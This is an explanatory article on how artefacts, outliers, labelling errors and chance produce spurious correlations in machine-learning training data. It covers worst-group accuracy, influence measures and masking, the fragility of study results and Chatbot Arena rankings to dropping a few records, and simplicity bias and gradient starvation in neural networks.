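# Spurious correlations learned from artefacts and anomalies in training data

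## What a spurious correlation is and how artefacts produce one

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the data and the right answer that holds in the training data but fails where people intend to use the model. Many come from artefacts, which are features that arise from how people collected, labelled, processed or stored the data rather than from the thing under study. Suppose most of the X-rays of sick patients in a collection come from one scanner, which prints a small letter in the corner. A model can score well on the collection by detecting the letter, but it will then do badly at a hospital whose scanner doesn't print one.

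Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of shortcut learning, opens with the horse and argues that modern models behave the same way.

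### Features, labels and training

A record is one item of data, such as a photograph, a patient's chart or a day's sales in a shop. Its features are the model's inputs, such as pixels, words or blood pressure, and its label is the answer the model should give, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Developers fit the model on a training set of labelled records, then measure its performance on a held-back test set. They usually make the two sets by shuffling one collection and splitting it.

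The standard way to fit a model is empirical risk minimisation. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, and the training procedure searches for the settings θ of the model f that make the average penalty over the N training records as small as possible. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, starts from models trained in this way. Written out, the average penalty to be made small is:

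$$L(\theta)=\frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1),\,y_1)+\ell(f_\theta(x_2),\,y_2)+\cdots+\ell(f_\theta(x_N),\,y_N)}{N}$$

Here x_i is the features of record i and y_i is its label. The formula does not distinguish legitimate features from accidental ones, so a model can use any feature that lowers the average loss. A core feature, like the shape of an animal, is relevant to the label in every setting where the task arises. A spurious feature is one with a spurious correlation to the label, like the letter in the corner of the X-ray. A model can also lower its average loss by memorisation, which means fitting a training record using details specific to that record that don't help with new cases.

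Every record has the same weight in the formula, 1/N, but one record far from the rest can change the fitted model a lot. Statisticians call a record influential if removing it would noticeably change the fit.

### Four kinds of oddity

People who clean data tend to throw several different things into one bin. A shop's sales database can supply an example of each.

When till software writes a zero for every day the network failed, those zeros are an artefact, because they reflect the network failures rather than anything the customers did.

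An outlier is a record whose values lie far from those of most others, such as a day with 900 sales in a shop that normally makes 60. The figure may be a typing error, or it may be correct because three coaches of tourists stopped outside that day.

An atypical record is a true record made under unusual conditions, such as a week's sales during a promotion. It need not be an outlier. If the weather was terrible that week, the total may look ordinary, and a search for extreme values would miss it.

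A labelling error is a record with the wrong label, as when a clerk files a returned coat as a sale. The record's features may all be normal.

The categories overlap, since a mistyped figure can also be an influential outlier. Distinguishing them is still useful because deleting an atypical record, unlike deleting a labelling error, removes accurate information.

### How an artefact becomes tied to a label

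An artefact can help a model predict the label only if it appears more often with some labels than with others. For example, a model can use a logo to identify cow photographs if the logo is on most of them and few of the others, but not if it is on every photograph. *UNMASK* states this condition as an inequality between the probability of the label given the attribute and the probability of the label overall. Such a difference can arise in several ordinary ways.

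The most general way artefacts produce a spurious correlation is through the selection of cases. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, imagine a collection in which every picture of a waterbird has a photographer's signature and no picture of a landbird does. They call this correlation sampling-induced because it comes from how the pictures were gathered. They contrast it with world-induced correlations, which exist independently of data collection, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Both kinds can mislead a model that ought to recognise the bird, but only sampling-induced correlations are artefacts in the strict sense. Careless web scraping is one common source of these artefacts.

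Equipment can also produce spurious correlations, and often does in medicine. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) warns that some instruments and devices accompany certain procedures or disease stages because of workflow or institutional habit, though no clinician would think they cause the outcome. It recommends collecting data so that such factors vary within every class. This is sometimes impossible, as when only the specialist centre owns the better scanner and only the sickest patients go there.

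Annotators, the people who label the data, can also introduce spurious correlations. Someone with four thousand customer reviews to label may start marking anything in capital letters as "angry". The label then depends partly on capitalisation, and a model that predicts it from capitals is correct according to the data.

Data processing can also produce a spurious correlation, without any human judgement on the individual record. Suppose a clinic's database stores −1 when a patient has not had a blood test, and doctors skip the test for patients who look well. The value −1 is then correlated with the label "healthy", but this correlation disappears at a clinic that tests everyone.

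Finally, a few odd records may be enough to produce a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the survey, lists sampling noise among the causes. Such noise is hard to avoid. Suppose a collection of reviews is half positive and half negative, and a rare word unrelated to the verdict occurs in four of them. The chance that all four reviews have the same verdict is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. Among a thousand such words, about 125 will look like perfect predictors.

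All of these arise by accident. Steinmann and colleagues point out that people also plant such associations on purpose to sabotage a model, mark ownership of it or study the problem.

### 500 cows and 500 camels

A popular example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by classifying the landscape instead of the animal.

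Suppose the collection has 500 cows and 500 camels, with 475 of the cows on grass and 475 of the camels on sand. The other 25 cows are on sand and the other 25 camels are on grass. These 50 pictures are the conflicting examples, which are records where the spurious feature appears with a label other than its usual one or is missing where it usually appears. Two rules could be used to classify the pictures. The first answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The second uses the animal's shape and gets 92% right on any background, because shapes are harder to make out.

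| Group | Pictures | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 95% | 92% |

If the penalty is simply one point per mistake, the background rule has an average loss of 0.05 and the shape rule 0.08. Empirical risk minimisation, given this choice, picks the background. (Trained networks have further reasons to favour it, which belong to the theory of how they learn.)

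The test set does not correct this choice, because its pictures reflect the same photographers' habits as the training pictures. A developer who draws 200 more pictures in the same way can expect about 190 to fit the pattern and 10 to conflict with it, so the background rule again scores about 95% and beats the shape rule. In a dry region where four cows in five stand on sand, however, the model recognises only one cow in five.

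Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure for this fault. One sorts the test records into groups g, each a combination of a label y and a spurious feature a, computes the accuracy in every group, and reports the lowest:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{wg}(f)=\min_{g=(y,a)}\Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid g\big)$$

This measure is 0% for the background rule and 92% for the shape rule. Ye and colleagues also list two related measures. The background rule scores 50% on the plain mean over the groups and 0% on the mean over the conflicting groups alone.

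The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also appears on real datasets. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) compared training methods on two standard datasets, one of birds against land and water backgrounds and one of celebrity faces. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation had the best average accuracy, but its accuracy dropped the most in the worst group. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes this pattern as common across benchmarks and lists image textures, backgrounds, infrequent words and clinical rules of thumb among the features responsible.

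Worst-group accuracy has its own weaknesses. Someone has to know that the background matters and record it for every test picture. The groups of interest are also small by construction. If a test set of 200 pictures has five cows on sand, a single picture moves that group's score by 20 percentage points. And a low score does not prove that the model relied on the background, since cows on sand might be harder to see.

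The measure fails if there are no conflicting examples. If all 500 cows had stood on grass and all 500 camels on sand, the background rule would score 100% in every group that exists, and no test drawn from that collection could distinguish it from a perfect rule. In that case, it helps to run an external test on data from a different source, such as another country's photographs or another hospital's scans.

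Arjovsky and colleagues use this point to argue against routinely shuffling data. The American NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a popular dataset derived from it, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had a similar mix of writers. This made the two sets comparable but discarded the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

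### The dispute over the word

So far "spurious" has meant that an association fails where people want to use the model. Some people define the word differently, and the definition affects which correlations count as faults.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it arises by chance or because a third variable causes both. Machine-learning papers still use this sense. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, draws variables as points and direct causes as arrows, and calls an association spurious if no arrow corresponds to it. *Probing the Probes* (2025), on methods for finding concepts inside a network, uses a similar definition, in which a feature is spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it.

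Non-causal associations can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the peak brightness of the night. Altering the tide would not change the light, so the correlation between the two is spurious in the statistician's sense. But it reflects a stable fact of nature, and a model that predicted tides from night-time light might do reasonably well.

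Arjovsky and colleagues therefore tie the word to stability: a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. In their version of the cow story, 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another. That shift is the evidence against the background, whereas the look of a cow stays put. They also give a small calculation in which each variable is built from the one before, plus random noise:

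$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{noise}(\sigma^2),\quad Y \leftarrow X_1+\text{noise}(\sigma^2),\quad X_2 \leftarrow Y+\text{noise}(1)$$

The number in brackets is the variance of the noise, and the task is to predict Y. A straight-line fit of Y on X₁ has slope 1 for any σ². A fit on X₂ has slope σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.98 when it is 20. For a model trained only on those two settings, X₂ would be an excellent predictor of Y, but when σ² is 0.1, the correct slope drops to 0.17.

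In this example, Y causes X₂, so there is an arrow between them. Their association is therefore genuine by the rule in *The Trap of Trajectory*, but Arjovsky and colleagues call it spurious. The association between tides and moonlight is spurious by the first rule but not by Arjovsky and colleagues' definition. Each definition excludes some associations that the other accepts, so neither is just a stricter version of the other.

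Stability has the practical advantage of being testable with data from several settings, but the test works only if the spurious correlation differs between those settings. If every hospital in a study uses the same scanner, the scanner's mark will look as stable as the disease. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method of Arjovsky and colleagues to text, calls this variation between settings a crucial assumption and builds its training sets to satisfy it.

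A third camp uses "spurious" to mean unwanted. For Steinmann and colleagues, a correlation is spurious if the feature is not relevant to the intended task. The water behind a bird is a spurious feature when a model is meant to identify the species, but it becomes the relevant feature, and the bird the distraction, when the task is to identify the habitat. Steinmann and colleagues do not define spuriousness by the strength of the correlation. They criticise the 2024 survey by Ye and colleagues for defining spurious features as non-predictive of the label, because a spurious correlation can be perfect, as it would be if all the cows were on grass. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines relevance with statistics by calling a trait spurious if it is independent of the task in a language model's broad original training data, and so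 not needed to do the task well.

To find out what researchers mean by "spurious" in practice, Bell and Wang coded 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation, allowing more than one reason per paper. In 44% of the papers the objection was that the correlation failed to generalise, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that it was unlike human judgement. Only 4% relied on causal definitions. The counts depend on Bell and Wang's own coding and on a search for particular phrases, and they don't show which usage is right, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the field means "non-causal".

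Their sharper objection is to the stability definition. No correlation holds under every conceivable shift in the data, so "does not generalise" is incomplete unless the target data are specified, and they rarely are in papers. This seems correct, and it means that the second definition depends on intention, as the third does. For example, the correlation between cows and grass is not spurious for a farmer who will only ever photograph cows in green fields, but it becomes spurious if he sells the model to a neighbour with a sandy paddock.

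## Calculation: how one record can create or reverse an association

Ordinary regression fits a straight line to data, and simple algebra gives the exact effect of one odd record on that line. Suppose n records each have two measurements, x and y, which are uncorrelated and standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now add one record at (k, k), which lies k standard deviations above the mean on both measurements, as a promotion week might in a shop's records of advertising and sales.

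Both means move from 0 to k/(n + 1). The sums of products and of squares around the new means are:

$$S_{xy}=k^2-\frac{k^2}{n+1}=\frac{n\,k^2}{n+1},\qquad S_{xx}=S_{yy}=n+\frac{n\,k^2}{n+1}=\frac{n\,(k^2+n+1)}{n+1}$$

The correlation r is S_xy divided by the square root of S_xx × S_yy. Most of the terms cancel:

$$r=\frac{k^2}{k^2+n+1}$$

The least-squares line minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Its slope is S_xy/S_xx, which is the same number here.

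| Position of the added point | 19 other records | 99 other records | 9,999 other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| k = 100 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

One point at k = 10 among 99 unrelated records therefore gives r = 0.5. Under the usual significance test, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance in 100 records is less than one in a million. But the test assumes approximately normal data, and the other 99 records show no association.

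As the last column shows, a single point has to be very extreme to matter among 10,000, but larger collections usually contain more odd records. If a share q of all the records sits at (k, k), the same algebra gives r = qk²/(1 + qk²), which doesn't depend on the size of the collection. For example, when 1% of the records lie ten standard deviations out, r is 0.5.

An added point can also reverse an association. If the original n records have correlation ρ instead of zero, the formula becomes:

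$$r=\frac{k^2+(n+1)\rho}{k^2+n+1}$$

With 99 records and ρ = −0.5, the correlation reaches zero when k is about 7.1, and at k = 10 it is +0.25.

### What a median-based fit does

Least squares is sensitive to distant points because it squares the errors. The Theil–Sen fit avoids this by taking the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. A hundred records make 4,950 pairs, and the odd record belongs to only 99 of them. Even if all 99 of those slopes are above the old median, the new median moves only to about the 51st percentile of the ordinary slopes. For independent, bell-shaped data, the fitted slope is then roughly 0.03, compared with 0.5 for least squares. With 19 ordinary records plus the odd one, the slopes are about 0.18 for Theil–Sen and 0.83 for least squares.

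This protection can fail once odd records make up more than about 29% of the data, because over half of the pairs then include one and the median can take any value.

The median fit also has a drawback, because it ignores the point at (10, 10) even if that point is a true record of the one week with heavy advertising. That record may be the only evidence about heavy advertising.

### Leverage and Cook's distance

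Statisticians split a record's effect on a line into two parts. One is leverage, which measures how far the record's x lies from the others:

$$h_i=\frac{1}{N}+\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}$$

N is the total number of records. The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, so the average in a set of 100 records is 0.02. The point at (10, 10) has a leverage of 0.505.

The other part is the residual e_i, the vertical gap between the record and the fitted line. A record with high leverage need not be influential, because it may lie exactly where the other records would have put the line anyway. Cook's distance combines the two parts into one measure of how much all the model's predictions move when someone deletes the record:

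$$D_i=\frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

Here p is the number of fitted coefficients (two for a line) and s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by N − p. A common rule of thumb is to inspect any record with D above 1. The point at (10, 10) has a D of 16.7.

Residuals alone can miss an influential record. The added point has a residual of kn/(k² + n + 1), which rises and then falls as k grows, because a very distant point pulls the line almost all the way to itself. The residual is 4.95 at k = 10 but only 0.98 at k = 100, so the record that distorted the fit looks ordinary. Cook's distance still detects it, because the formula divides by (1 − h)², which is then tiny.

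### Masking

Cook's distance measures the effect of deleting one record at a time, so it is unreliable when outliers come in groups. This can easily happen when the same faulty sensor or careless clerk produces several records. Each set in the table has 100 records in total, and the ordinary ones have zero correlation.

| Outliers | Slope | Residual of each | Cook's distance of each | Slope after deleting one |
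|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at (10, 10) | 0.50 | 4.95 | 16.7 | 0 |
| One at (100, 100) | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 2,460 | 0 |
| Two at (100, 100) | 0.995 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

Adding a second copy of the distant point cuts its Cook's distance from about 2,460 to 0.12. If an analyst deletes either copy, the other keeps the fitted line in place, so neither appears to matter. *Outliagnostics* (2019), a paper on visualising outliers, describes this effect, called masking, and its opposite, swamping, in which an outlier makes an ordinary record look unusual. Swamping also occurs here, as an ordinary record at (−2, 2) has a residual of about 4, eight times that of either copy of the distant point.

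*Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) uses the same approach to build a hard test for methods that detect influential records. It replaces ten of 100 records with near-copies of the most extreme one, shifted further out, and predicts that leaving out one record at a time will miss many of them.

There are too many groups of records to test by deleting each one in turn. A set of 1,000 records contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

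### The smallest set of records that flips a conclusion

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) proposed a shortcut for finding how few records one would have to drop from a study to change the sign of its result, change whether it is statistically significant, or produce a significant result in the opposite direction.

They give every record a weight w, which is 1 if the record is in the data and 0 if it is not. They then calculate how quickly the result φ changes as each weight moves slightly away from 1. This rate is the record's influence score:

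$$\psi_i=\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1},\qquad \phi(\text{after dropping a set } D)\approx\phi-\sum_{i\in D}\psi_i$$

The analyst ranks the records by score, removes those that most strongly support the original conclusion until the predicted change is large enough to reverse it, and fits the model again without them. Because the scores are approximate, the refit is needed to check the prediction. If the conclusion flips, the analyst has proved that removing a set of that size can flip it, even if the search was crude.

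Broderick and colleagues applied this to published economic studies. One was a randomised trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) among 16,561 households in Mexico. Another studied an Oregon lottery for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. A third examined how Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, affected both recipients and their ineligible neighbours.

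| Result | Change | Records dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit, business profit | Sign flips | 1 | 0.01% |
| Microcredit, business profit | Significant in the opposite direction | 15 | 0.09% |
| Medicaid, days of unimpaired activity | No longer significant | 10 | 0.05% |
| Medicaid, days of unimpaired activity | Sign flips | 73 | 0.33% |
| Medicaid, health better than "fair" | Sign flips | 275 | 1.18% |
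| Progresa, ineligible neighbours, last period | No longer significant | 3 | 0.07% |
| Progresa, ineligible neighbours, last period | Sign flips | 30 | 0.70% |
| Progresa, poor recipients, last period | Sign flips | 697 | 6.63% |

The single Mexican household is the most quoted of these, but I would not put it at the centre of the case.

The trial's original estimate was a loss of 4.55 dollars a fortnight with a standard error of 5.88, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without that household, the estimate becomes a gain of 0.40 dollars. Broderick and colleagues also prove that, in a large enough sample, dropping a small fixed share of the records can always make a non-significant result significant. The Medicaid results are more troubling because most of them had passed the usual tests comfortably.

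A result can be statistically significant even when dropping 1% of the records would reverse it. A significance test compares the estimate with its standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of dropping the most influential 1% does not shrink in the same way. With 20,000 records and influence scores that follow a bell curve, the formulas of Broderick and colleagues show that an estimate between 2 and about 3.8 standard errors from zero is significant, yet dropping 1% of the records can reverse its sign. For the most lopsided scores, the upper limit is about 14 standard errors.

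This can happen without an outlier or a faulty model. The Progresa researchers had already removed ineligible households with very high consumption, and the results for the remaining households were still fragile. The records that the method picks out are therefore not necessarily errors. Broderick and colleagues advise more caution about applying the study's result to a somewhat different population. They do not advise deleting the records or discarding the study.

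No real accident removes exactly the worst records, but people who refuse a survey or move away are not a random selection either. The population a policy reaches also always differs a little from the one in the trial.

The shortcut can also miss real fragility. For the slope of a line, the exact effect of deleting one record is its influence score divided by 1 − h. With the lone point at (100, 100), the score is about 0.01 and the true effect is 0.99. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, produced this failure with 1,000 points on a slope of −1 and one outlier a million units out on both axes. The fitted slope was nearly +1, but the method selected one of the 1,000 points to drop instead of the outlier.

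Huang, Burt and colleagues then tested a group of outliers. A thousand points again sloped downwards, but ten more, far to the right and higher up, changed the overall slope to +0.52. Choosing points by adding up the effects of deleting each one alone selected a mixture of ordinary points and outliers, and dropping those did not change the sign. A greedy search, which deletes the most influential record, refits the line and repeats, found exactly the ten outliers and recovered a slope of −0.99. They found no realistic dataset on which the greedy search with exact deletions failed, although it does fail on some artificially constructed ones.

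### Two votes out of 57,477

The same calculation applies to rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores θ with the Bradley–Terry model, a form of regression in which the probability that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

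Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the leader. They used older public vote datasets, from when two preview versions of GPT-4 held the top two places on Chatbot Arena, and added basketball and tennis results for comparison.

| Ranking | Judge | Records dropped | Share |
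|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
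| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Expert annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, a leading GPT-4 version lost to a model ranked far below it. One question was about packaging Python code and the other was about C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang, Shen and colleagues showed the answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which chose GPT-4's both times. The votes were therefore unusual but not necessarily mistakes, since a visitor may have wanted the shorter answer.

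Removing votes at random has far less effect. Removing a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575) left the leader in first place in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders of the other rankings stayed first in every trial.

Much of the fragility arises because the top models' scores were so close. Two votes can decide a near-tie even when the scores are not badly wrong. After Huang, Shen and colleagues excluded every comparison involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes. After they excluded the second- to fifth-placed models, it required removing 63. That is still only 0.1% of the collection, so close scores do not fully explain the fragility. MT-bench's ranking was less fragile, perhaps because of its chosen questions and expert judges, though it also compared only six models.

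### Associations that arise by chance

An association can also appear without any odd or especially influential record when someone examines a great many features. Suppose a collection has n records and p features, all unrelated to the label. Each feature's sample correlation with the label will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For bell-shaped data, *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution, but an approximation is enough to estimate the largest correlation.

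The probability that one correlation exceeds t in size, in either direction, is at most about e^(−nt²/2). Among p features, the expected number exceeding t is p times that. The largest correlation should lie near the point where this expected number falls to one:

$$p\,e^{-nt^2/2}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}$$

With 10,000 features and 100 records, t is √(18.4/100), or 0.43. This approximation is slightly too high; using the exact distribution instead gives 0.38. So the most strongly correlated of 10,000 irrelevant features will have a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the label.

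Combining features can produce even larger spurious correlations. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulated 60 records with 800 and then 6,400 independent variables, and the largest correlation rose with the number of variables. The best combination of four irrelevant variables could correlate very highly with the target. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) considers a gene-expression model whose predictions, based on 25 selected measurements, had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. The fair comparison is with the best fit that 25 measurements chosen from an equally large pool of irrelevant ones could achieve.

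Collecting more records weakens chance associations, but deleting any one record hardly changes them. With 10,000 records instead of 100, the largest of the 10,000 correlations falls to about 0.04. More data does not reduce the effect of outliers if they still make up 1% of the records. A held-back test set will also reveal a chance association, provided nobody used the test records to choose the features, because new records will not repeat the coincidence. It will not reveal that a model relies on the grass behind the cows, because the grass appears in the test pictures too.

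### From a line to a network

These calculations prove that a few records can create or reverse an association in a model with a handful of coefficients. They do not show whether the same happens in a large neural network, and there are reasons to expect the result to differ.

A straight line can accommodate a distant point only by tilting, which changes its predictions everywhere. A network with millions of parameters may be able to memorise an unusual record while leaving its other predictions almost unchanged. Its inputs are also often bounded. Image formats limit how bright a pixel can be, for example, so a watermark cannot gain influence simply by having extreme pixel values.

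On the other hand, a network can combine its inputs into a vast number of features, so chance associations can arise among far more features than the 10,000 columns of a spreadsheet. Researchers have extended influence scores to networks, where they are called influence functions, but a score for one record does not show which feature the network learned from it. That depends on how training selects among the features that fit the data.

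## Theory: why trained networks rely on an artefact

In the example of the 500 cows and 500 camels, the network learned the background rule because shapes were hard to make out. But because of how they learn, networks also rely on artefacts even when the core feature alone would give a perfect score.

Developers usually train a network by gradient descent. They begin with random weights, calculate which small change in the weights would reduce the average loss fastest, take a step in that direction and repeat. The learning rate controls the size of the step. When there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, the network gives each record a score f, whose sign is the prediction and whose size is the confidence. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss, and its slope determines how hard a record pulls on its own score at the next step:

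$$\ell=\ln\left(1+e^{-yf}\right),\qquad \text{pull}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,yf}}$$

The pull is 0.5 when f is zero. It drops to 0.007 when the network is confidently right (yf = 5) and rises to 0.993 when it is confidently wrong (yf = −5).

### Simplicity bias

Networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A classifier needs only one cut-off if every positive record has a high value and every negative one a low value, but it needs four if the labels alternate in five bands along the feature's range.

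Shah and colleagues built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the records, which breaks its link to the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling all the complex features together, even 249 of them, did not change accuracy. The networks could learn the complex features once the researchers removed the simple one, so lack of capacity does not explain why they ignored those features.

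Four standard image networks learned from pictures that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks. All four relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature was 95% accurate and the complex features were 100% accurate. Six networks still used only the simple feature and scored 94–95% on new records. A search over learning rates and three other training settings did not fix this.

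Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, a particular random starting point and an artificial dataset with d coordinates. After training, the weight on the simple coordinate is roughly √d times the weight on the complex one. The theorem covers very wide networks but does not apply to photographs.

Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious features are simple. An artefact might count as simple because, for example, a scanner's letter occupies the same few pixels in every X-ray, whereas pneumonia looks different from patient to patient. But features are hard to define outside artificial data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) criticises the earlier evidence on this ground and gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

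Simplicity bias can also do harm without an artefact. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can worsen a model's performance on one group of records merely because that group is more complex for the model, even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias explains which feature a network learns first, but not why training doesn't add the core feature afterwards. Explaining that requires looking at the gradient.

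Suppose a network has learned to score X-rays by the letter in the corner, and classifies them correctly with yf = 5 whenever the letter fits the label. Each of those X-rays now has only about one seventy-fifth of its original effect on the weights, even though it still contains signs of the disease. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and described it for features of different frequency, where common features leave too little gradient for rare ones.

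*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned the idea into a definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data and z₂* the network's response to another feature at the end of training. The first starves the second if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)}<0$$

Strengthening one feature makes the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves that this happens whenever the two features have different strengths and training couples them. The proof assumes two labels, two interacting features, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

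In a thought experiment from the paper, a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows. The positions also contain all the information needed to learn chess, but once the network has learned to follow the arrows, it gets almost no training signal to extract that information.

The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, is meant to limit excessive confidence in one feature. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, which prevents the easy records from losing almost all their influence on training. One test used coloured handwritten digits. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, the best possible accuracy was 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy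 on the test pictures, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%.

The network had still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, which means that both relied on the colour and so made errors. But with spectral decoupling, the network was less confident about colour and had also learned the shapes, so shape usually determined its answer.

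On celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training set, worst-group accuracy in recognising hair colour rose from 40% to 83%. These gains should be discounted somewhat, because in the digit test the settings for every method could be tuned on the test data, and the version used for the photographs had four settings to tune.

Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature still predicts the label in the new setting, a network that ignores weaker features avoids fitting those that matched the label only by chance in the training data.

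### Two skews in the data

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, thought these explanations incomplete. Networks also fail when the core feature is both simple and perfectly predictive and the spurious one is not, so they studied tasks that ought to be easy. Their conditions were that:

- the core feature determines the label completely
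- its distribution is the same in training and in use
- the spurious feature is independent of the core feature among records with the same label
- the spurious feature takes only two values in training
- the two features occupy separate inputs, so the model does not have to disentangle them.

The simplest such task has four kinds of record, like the cows and camels. The core feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature is By in a share p of the records and −By in the rest. Gradient descent on a linear classifier, run indefinitely, approaches the maximum-margin solution, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap. Here that solution ignores the spurious feature, however strong the correlation, as long as some conflicting examples exist. Yet trained models do use such features, and Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons.

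One is that training time is always limited. At the start, every record has the same pull, so the first steps increase the spurious weight in proportion to pB − (1 − p)B, or (2p − 1)B. In the cow and camel collection, p is 0.95, so the push is 0.9B. Later steps should undo this, but by then the pulls have weakened. For a linear classifier with a closely related loss, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the spurious part of the score to the core part shrinks only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 therefore only halves the ratio. They call the underlying imbalance in the number of records a statistical skew.

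To isolate it in neural networks, they made two copies of each picture, one with an artefact that agreed with the label and one with an artefact that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the agreeing pictures until these outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. This changed how often each picture counted in training, but not where the data points lay. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the artefact, for both digits and photographs.

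The other reason, a geometric skew, affects even the maximum-margin solution. On real images, separating more records requires larger weights, possibly because a larger sample includes more hard cases. It is therefore cheap to let the artefact handle the many ordinary records and use small core weights for the few conflicting ones. Let R be the size of the core weights needed to fit the conflicting records alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the records. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight w satisfies:

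$$1-2\sqrt{R}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac{1}{R}-1$$

When R is 1/100, w is at least 0.8. Flipping the artefact's sign then lowers a record's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any record that scored about 1. When R is close to 1, w must be close to zero.

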